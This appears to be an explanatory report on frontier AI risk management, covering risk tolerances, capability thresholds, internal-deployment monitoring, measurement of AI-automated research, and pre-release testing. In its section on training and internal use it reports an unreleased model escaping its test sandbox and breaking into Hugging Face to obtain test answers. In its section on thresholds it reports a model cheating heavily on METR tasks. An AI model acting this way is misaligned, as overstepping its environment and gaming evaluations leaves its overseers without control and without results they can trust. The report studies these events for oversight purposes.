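In this example with invented numbers, criminals launch 200 attacks of a certain kind each year before an AI model is released. Two percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. With the model, they launch 300 attacks a year and 4 percent succeed.

- without the model: 200 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million a year
- with the model: 300 × 0.04 × $5 million = $60 million a year

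The model adds $40 million a year in losses, and safeguards halve this to $20 million. That is below the tolerance of $25 million, so the developer may release the model.

Now suppose the experts believe the success rate with the model could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The added loss after safeguards then ranges from $12.5 million to $50 million. It exceeds the tolerance once the success rate rises above about 4.7 percent, which is less than one percentage point above the original estimate.

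| Success rate with the model | Added loss without safeguards | Added loss if safeguards halve it | Cut needed to meet the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $25 million | $12.5 million | None |
| 4% | $40 million | $20 million | 37.5% |
| 6% | $70 million | $35 million | 64% |
| 8% | $100 million | $50 million | 75% |

The last column gives the control threshold for each success rate. The developer could strengthen the safeguards until they cut the increase by 75 percent, pay for tests that narrow the range, or delay the release. It could also release the model if the tolerance allowed some chance of exceeding the limit. A tolerance should therefore include a required level of confidence, because "probably under $25 million" and "95 percent sure to be under $25 million" could lead to opposite decisions.

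Even the wide range leaves out the possibility that more criminals will join in if attacks succeed more often, a link that Murray and colleagues don't yet model. If a success rate of 8 percent also raised the number of attacks to 400, the added loss after safeguards would be $70 million. Rare disasters matter too, since a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion attack adds $10 million to the expected loss, enough to push the original $20 million over the limit. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such extremes, and recommend modelling them separately.

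### Why capability is only a proxy for risk

Most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical rule requires the company to apply certain protections if a model can give a certain kind of help with an attack. This resembles an indicator pair, and Campos and colleagues treat capability as the most important risk indicator. But these rules usually don't state a risk tolerance, so nobody can tell whether the protections are strong enough.

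Risk can also change while capability stays the same. In the worked example, suppose thieves steal the model and share it, and the number of attacks rises to 600. The success rate is still 4 percent, but the added loss is $100 million, and the stolen copies may have no safeguards at all. If companies instead improved their defences and the success rate fell back to 2 percent, 300 attacks would add only $10 million in losses. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases. Testing each ability separately can also miss a danger that arises only when a model combines several abilities, each below its own threshold.

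Some companies have put numbers in their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives four examples from frameworks published between 2023 and 2025:

- Magic used a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks.
- Meta referred to vulnerabilities that expert teams would need a month or more to find.
- OpenAI's first framework suggested a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, which the company later dropped for unknown reasons.
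- xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks.

Each number covers one part of the chain. The first three concern the attacker's costs, skill or speed, and xAI's concerns the damage. To limit the risk itself, a company would need to estimate all the parts together.

Capability thresholds still have a practical advantage, because a developer can measure capability before release but can only guess how many criminals will use the model. A risk model can supply the justification these thresholds lack. In the worked example, with safeguards that halve the increase, the developer could find the test score that experts associate with a 4.7 percent success rate, set the threshold somewhat below it, and then monitor only the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they turn a risk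 tolerance into indicators in this way.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of what remains unsolved at each stage of the process, reports that companies often leave this margin out. However, the Code doesn't require providers to express risks in numbers. They may describe a risk as "moderate" or place it on a grid of probability and impact.

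### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The $25 million tolerance applies to marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline situation. In the example, the baseline is a world without the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use several other baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

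The choice of baseline can decide whether a model meets the limit. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model adds $20 million to yearly losses. Every model meets the $25 million limit when compared with its predecessor, yet yearly losses end up $100 million higher. If the baseline were the world before the first release, the second model would already fail, because the total increase would be $40 million. Ziosi and colleagues describe this danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

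If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, a company can fairly argue that withholding its own prevents little harm. This is relevant to judging the effect of one release, but it is a weaker reason for accepting the combined risk from all models, since every company can point to the others. The argument also fails if the competitor's safeguards are better, because criminals would then prefer the new model. European transport regulation uses a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. But railways, unlike frontier AI, have long accident records that show what level of safety a new system has to match.

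An assessor should report both the increase over what competitors already offer and the increase since a fixed date. No company controls the second figure, so a regulator would have to set the limit for it.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that unprecedented disasters have no past frequencies from which to estimate their probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't even list the possible catastrophes, partly because they tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes generating catastrophic scenarios systematically. The nine cyber models illustrate the problem, since the researchers favoured already common attacks and left out completely new kinds of attack.

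Insurers face a similar difficulty with terrorism. Under a programme the United States created in 2002, they must estimate every year what attacks that have never happened would cost them. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would help estimate the damage from an event more than its probability. Breaking an event into steps helps estimate the probability, because there are records of some steps. Nobody has used an AI-designed pathogen to start a pandemic, but people have tried to obtain dangerous materials. Loss of control is harder to estimate because it has no precedent without AI.

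Critics also warn of false precision. Ziosi and colleagues note that a single score can hide uncertainty and make unlike risks seem comparable. Supporters of numerical estimates reply that verbal descriptions hide more. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, the modellers have to explain why, whereas a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that assessors should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more.

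Both sides have a point, because whether a risk estimate is useful depends on how its range of uncertainty compares with the limit. Human and simulated estimates of the ransomware risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, so an estimate of $20 million is too uncertain to establish that the risk is below a limit of $25 million. But if the whole range were above the limit, the developer would have good reason to stop, even without an exact figure.

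Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept. They also wanted estimates of the chance that a company fails to foresee a dangerous capability, or foresees it but fails to detect it. Better estimates of known risks wouldn't remove the need for these. A developer could add an allowance for such failures to its total. There is no established way to choose its size, but leaving it out treats the chance of such failures as zero.

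These models are less reliable than those of a power plant because attackers adapt and look for the weakest part of the safety system. The nine cyber models leave out new defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, both of which raise the estimates. They also leave out new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimates, so the overall direction of the error is unclear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which presents a newer model of cyber harm, likewise assumes that AI gives defenders no help. It treats extra attacks as a fraction of the existing number, which could be far too low if AI systems come to launch attacks on their own. The best available response is to revise forecasts often and limit them to short periods, as Murray and colleagues do by looking only about a year ahead.

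The last objection is that companies profit from setting a high risk tolerance for themselves. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set it through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, they want companies to publish their tolerances, consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. Collman and colleagues doubt that companies will do so honestly, because a frank estimate could discourage investors and lead to regulation.

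Publishing the tolerance wouldn't be enough, because the company also chooses the estimates. In the worked example, a developer facing an estimated success rate of 8 percent could meet the limit by finding experts who said 4 percent, without changing the tolerance or the safeguards. Whoever sets the tolerance should therefore also have a say in who makes the estimates.

### What remains unsolved at each step

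Ziosi and colleagues divide the process into five stages and list open problems at each. Several of their co-authors work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework of Campos and colleagues and the nine cyber models, so the review is not an independent endorsement of those methods. The problems it identifies are real all the same, as the ransomware case shows:

| Stage | Open problem | In the ransomware case |
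|---|---|---|
| Planning | How to tie limits to actual harm and allow for foreseeable misuse | Who decides that $25 million is acceptable, and over what baseline? |
| Identification | How to include the model's tools and setting, and events with no precedent | Would the model be more dangerous with access to a live network? |
| Analysis | How to combine tests, usage data and incident reports in one estimate | What should an assessor do if tests suggest 8 percent success but few attacks appear in the records? |
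| Evaluation | How to apply limits consistently and add up different risks | Does the model pass if ransomware is within its limit but fraud isn't? |
| Mitigation | How to show that safeguards last | Will they still halve the increase after six months of attempts to get round them? |

The worked example assumes that safeguards halve the increase, but that figure is hard to support because most AI safeguards have no long record of use. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Readers can't work out a failure rate from the number of successes alone, so they can't tell whether the right figure is a half or a tenth. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls for independent audits of how often people evade identity checks, get past refusals and monitoring, or steal the model. Such audits would give the estimate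 some basis, although attackers would keep looking for new methods.

Adding up the risks is difficult even with good estimates. If a model increases annual losses from ransomware, bank fraud and data theft by $20 million each, it stays within a $25 million limit for each risk, but the total increase is $60 million. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among risks, which would limit the total. However, this requires measuring every risk in the same unit, and there is no agreed way to convert discrimination or loss of control into dollars.

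In established risk management, a reduction in one risk can sometimes make up for an increase in another. An AI developer applying that rule could offset a higher chance of an engineered pandemic by reducing fraud. Setting a separate limit for each irreversible harm would prevent this, regardless of the total risk.

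## Assessing a model during training and internal use

A limit on risk helps only if the developer checks a model against it before harm can occur, which may be long before release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from the sealed environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards for the test, left it unsupervised and took a week to notice. OpenAI then shut the model down permanently, so an assessment planned for its release would never have happened.

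Most governance documents concentrate on deployment and what follows, but some risks arise earlier. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as soon as training produces them, and then run a copy without the developer's monitoring. Staff and automated agents also use new models before customers do. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Some of this work goes into the next model, so an agent's mistakes could carry over into it.

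### Four checkpoints before release

| Checkpoint | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 (large developers) | Who outside the company learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | No forecast required | The EU's AI Office |
| Tests during training | Light tests at trigger points that the provider chooses | Thresholds that the developer chooses, with no schedule | The AI Office on request, otherwise usually nobody before release |
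| Decision before internal use | No separate approval, though wider access can be a trigger point | A published procedure for reviewing risk before "extensive" internal use | The public sees the procedure but not the result |
| Review during internal use | Continued assessment throughout the lifecycle | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries, by default every three months |

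#### Forecasts

Before training starts, a developer can estimate a model's performance from the compute and data it plans to use. Caputo explains that "scaling laws" make this possible, because a model's prediction error falls at a fairly regular rate as compute and data increase. But prediction error is only loosely related to particular abilities, some of which have appeared without being forecast. Like compute thresholds, these forecasts don't account for gains that come after the main training run.

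A rough forecast is still useful, because strong security takes a long time to build. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be before training begins. The Commission learns from this notice that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. The Code's forecast of risk tiers, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, gives a better indication of the model's capabilities.

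#### Tests during training

A developer can save copies of a model as it trains and run automated tests on them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a fuller assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for improvements in algorithms. If the last assessed model had used 10^25 operations, the next assessment would be due at 4 × 10^25. If algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime, it would be due at 2 × 10^25.

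The Code lets providers define trigger points by compute, time, stage of development, user access or the model's tools. The tests don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluation, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Lighter tests keep costs down, but a provider that sets its trigger points far apart could miss a dangerous ability for months.

#### The decision to use a model internally

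Internal use of a model has no single launch date because it expands gradually, from a few researchers to a whole team and eventually to thousands of agents running on the model. A decision to allow internal use therefore has to specify who gets access, which tools the model can use and who monitors it. SB 53 doesn't define "extensive" internal use, so companies can set different thresholds.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that only its own staff use, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The index credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework, and the Chinese company Z.ai with some measures against the threats that internal deployment creates. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes points at which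 Anthropic's leadership, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can veto big advances in capability, though Anthropic can change that policy at any time.

The institute's survey of nine companies included three questions on internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, so it provides no answers about internal use at those four companies.

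#### Review during internal use

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this stage. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reads records of past activity and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. These figures measure how much monitoring takes place, but not how many harmful actions it misses. To estimate that, the company would have to plant harmful actions and count how many get through.

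Anthropic's policy also calls for a public risk report every three to six months. OpenAI said in September that it would publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and disclosed six cases, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Both practices are voluntary. The legal duty to report incidents is narrower, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

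### How much AI research does AI do?

Automated AI research is the hardest case for these checkpoints, because it happens almost entirely before release. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build a better AI, which then does more of the work on the one after that. Each model may arrive sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check it before it joins the research, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

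#### The share of work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Its scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, called "leads," AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI collaborates closely with people, and none was fully autonomous.

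Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

The 26 percent also doesn't measure speed. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, a project would finish in 74 percent of the usual time, or 1.35 times as fast. But if staff spent as long checking Claude's work as they used to spend doing it themselves, the project would finish no faster.

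OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish a research task on their own. It reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents completing 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

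#### Comparisons with human researchers

A controlled test can show what a model contributes without human help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results in eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model describes each experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model decides what to try next. Every participant uses the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison.

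Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each expert had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

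Inventing a new method is a more open problem. In a May 2026 benchmark of 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning, agents had to improve one component of a system or algorithm and show that the improvement held up across different settings and scales. The agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and were better at tuning existing methods than inventing new ones.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents did no better with two unpublished research questions. They had six days and a budget of thousands of dollars, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The evidence is limited, because the study covered only two questions and the reviewers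 knew that AI had written the papers.

#### The pace of improvement

A company's rate of progress shows the combined effect of all this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Its main conclusion, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain.

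The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that part of the evidence came from three models Anthropic had not released. The estimated acceleration on the company's benchmark index was 1.9 times with the newest of these models included, up from 1.7 times in an earlier estimate without them.

### Why the results differ

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because each measures a different part of research:

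| Measure | What the AI has to do | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Lead ordinary work under supervision | 26% of work | Anthropic's own models do the rating |
| TasteVal | Choose experiments for a problem that someone else has set | 2.3 times expert efficiency | Tasks give quick, clear feedback |
| Method-invention benchmark | Invent a better method for one component of a system | Far from reliably beating human methods | Each task covers only one component |
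| METR's assessment | Nothing specific, since it measures the company's progress | About twice the earlier rate | The cause is hard to isolate |

Models do best when they can see quickly whether an experiment worked, and worse when they have to decide which idea deserves weeks of effort. TasteVal does not test that kind of decision. *IdeaTaste* (2026) did, by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to write. On a measure of how well the ideas matched, the models reached only 18 percent of the human level. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply spotted opportunities that people missed.

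AI may speed up research a good deal even if it has weak judgement about ideas and can't do research alone. For example, people could choose the direction while AI runs ten experiments where staff used to run one. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's staff used AI mainly as an assistant. A checkpoint that tested only for full autonomy would miss an acceleration that had already begun. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for this reason, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

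Staff surveys are a poor substitute for these measures. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and even a real gain for one person doesn't speed up the company equally if everyone is waiting for the same computers.

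### What a threshold would have to specify

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring all activity in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. In a November comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from that report's assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

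The answer depends partly on whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only what AI causes. Suppose the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Overall progress has then crossed the threshold, but AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its former level, just short of the threshold.

Like a risk tolerance, the threshold needs a level of confidence. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, a rule that applied once doubling was possible would already be in force, while one that required near certainty would not. The first rule suits this risk better, because if a company waits for certainty, its models may improve again before the new safeguards are ready.

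The baseline also matters. METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more dramatic. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the "critical" threshold for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold while still being far from OpenAI's.

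Thresholds based on labour are even harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a roughly 40-fold gain in staff productivity, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. A threshold set at a tenfold gain would therefore be triggered much too early if Anthropic's estimate is right, and too late if Redwood's is.

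A test result can also depend on what counts as success. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable. The model would have crossed a 100-hour threshold under the second scoring rule but not the first.

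Finally, the rule needs a measurement schedule. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, as in TasteVal, it will quadruple between two reviews six months apart. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that measures of overall progress show an acceleration only after it has produced a better model. A sensible rule would let an early sign, such as a jump in the share of work that AI leads, trigger a fuller review, and would use the rate of progress to check the result later.

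### Should outsiders learn the results early?

Much of the evidence about automated research exists only inside companies. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, its progress had not sped up. That is much harder to argue given the internal models. If governments learn of an acceleration only when the resulting model goes on sale, they lose months in which they could have hired evaluators, tightened security requirements or asked the company to slow down. OpenAI itself wants the law to require companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. A legal duty would also make it harder for a company to stop publishing once the figures became embarrassing.

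The most serious argument against full publication is that it would expose trade secrets. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. If he is right, full publication would increase the risk that the report was meant to reveal, by helping other developers speed up too.

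This is a good reason not to publish training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold them from everyone outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine sensitive material under strict confidentiality, for example on company premises. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Financial auditors already work with confidential information in this way. However, each additional person with access could leak the material, and a regulator needs staff who can understand what they are reading.

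Companies can also object that results from an unfinished model are misleading. A model halfway through training may fail a test that it would pass a month later, or show a dangerous tendency that later training removes. Early results therefore need a date and a description of the model, its tools and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. But the objection has little force once staff are using the model to write the company's code, because a model that is ready for that work is also ready to be assessed.

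Testing can take far less compute than training. Running TasteVal six times on each of its eight tasks uses at most 1,920 chip-hours for experiments, while a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million on the same chips, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Staff time is scarcer, as METR spent 11 weeks at one company. Repeating such an assessment for every saved copy of every model would be unreasonable, so it makes sense that the Code combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments.

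A regulator could start by asking for a short confidential notice whenever a company gives a much more capable model to large numbers of staff or agents. The notice would state the date, the model's results on a few agreed measures, its access to company systems, and who can shut it down. The notice would not reveal how the company trained the model, and it would reach the regulator while there was still time to act.

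## Testing a model before release

A finished model can go through fuller tests than the copies that a developer saves during training. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Testers use five main methods, which measure different things:

| Kind of test | What testers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Put a fixed set of questions to the model and score the answers | What the model knows, and how it compares with others | The answers may have leaked into its training data |
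| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a flaw in real software | Whether it can carry out a whole piece of work | The model may reach the goal through a loophole |
| Expert red teaming | Have specialists probe the model or work with it on a hard problem | How good its help is, and failures that nobody predicted | Results depend on the experts and the time they have |
| Human uplift trial | Give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare their success | How much the model helps people | It is slow and needs many participants |
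| Safeguard test | Try to make the model answer requests it should refuse | How hard its protections are to get past | It covers only the attacks that testers try |

Developers often combine these methods. Anthropic assessed the biological risk of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests.

Testing safeguards requires the version of the model that customers will get, while testing capabilities requires a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for inability. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and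 less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. They can write better instructions, supply tools, allow more computing time and more attempts, or train the model further on the kind of task being tested. A model that succeeds without cheating can do the task, but one that fails may still have the ability, because more elicitation might have brought it out.

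The number of attempts a model gets can change the test result. A model that solves a task in 10 percent of attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. The 88 percent figure is more relevant to software attacks, where a criminal can run each attempt and see immediately whether it worked. The 10 percent figure is closer to the real danger in laboratory work, where one attempt may take weeks.

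Weak elicitation may also have affected the study of open-ended AI research described in the previous section, in which agents left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Better instructions might have led them to use it, so the rejected papers don't show the most those models could do.

How hard testers should try depends on the threat. To find out what a novice could do with a model, they should give it to novices with ordinary training. To find out what a state's weapons programme could do, they need specialists with time to build tools around it. Testers should also report how the score changed as they tried harder. If a model solves 20 percent of tasks on a budget of $10, 30 percent on $100 and 40 percent on $1,000, then 40 percent is not its limit. A company that wants to release a model has little reason to pay for a larger budget, so an assessor should be suspicious of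 a reassuring score if the company doesn't report how it changed with effort.

### What the common benchmarks leave out

Question benchmarks are the cheapest tests and the easiest to compare. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether these benchmarks cover the risks that the law addresses. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported, then chose five that cover general knowledge, common sense, hard reasoning, social bias and common falsehoods. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, and left out tests of coding and mathematics.

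The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each question with 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the EU's Code of Practice and recorded which ones the question tested. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. These shares overlap because one question can test several capabilities or propensities.

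The dangerous capabilities got very little attention:

| Capability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the large counts overstate how thoroughly the questions test these risks. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They count only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, so they test knowledge more than a tendency to make things up. Prandi and colleagues also calculated that 88.2 percent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, but that figure includes every question on hallucination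 and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3 percent of the set, are about persuasion and deception themselves.

To validate the classifier, researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, compared three language models with these labels, and picked the one that agreed best. Its agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect. These are good scores, but the sample, like the six documents used to test the MIT map's classifier, is too small to check the rarest categories. The sample probably contained none of the 17 weapons questions. The counts of zero are still plausible, because a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

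The main objection is that developers detect dangerous capabilities with specialised tests, which were outside the set, and don't rely on these benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to examine what companies publicly offer as evidence, and that confidential evaluations by outside groups don't help the public hold anyone to account. This answers only part of the objection. Their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported tests from SecureBio, a specialised biology evaluator, but the study didn't include those tests. Developers also describe much of their specialised testing in the public "system cards" they release with new models. The study therefore shows that a provider couldn't meet the Code with general benchmarks alone, but not that the missing capabilities go untested.

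Some of the gaps have narrowed since August 2025. TasteVal and the method-invention benchmark, both from 2026, measure parts of automated AI research, a subject the six benchmarks had no questions on. Anthropic now tests whether its models will break out of a deliberately weakened test environment. Researchers have also built public benchmarks for cheating and for the strength of safeguards. But providers still mostly have to design their own tests for the Code's four specified risks.

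### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model may answer biology questions better than experts and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone got safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

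The participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) managed this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6 percent, that interval puts the AI group's rate between about 1.6 and 17 percent. The trial found no statistically significant effect, but its results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success.

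The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated how often the novices would succeed, predicting 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

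Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

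Weak elicitation is part of the explanation, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may have needed to see the techniques, or may not have known enough to recognise a bad answer.

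The result applies to novices who used models from mid-2025, and doesn't show what trained biologists could do with the same models or what novices could do with later ones. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, so it can't show that anyone could carry out the whole process alone.

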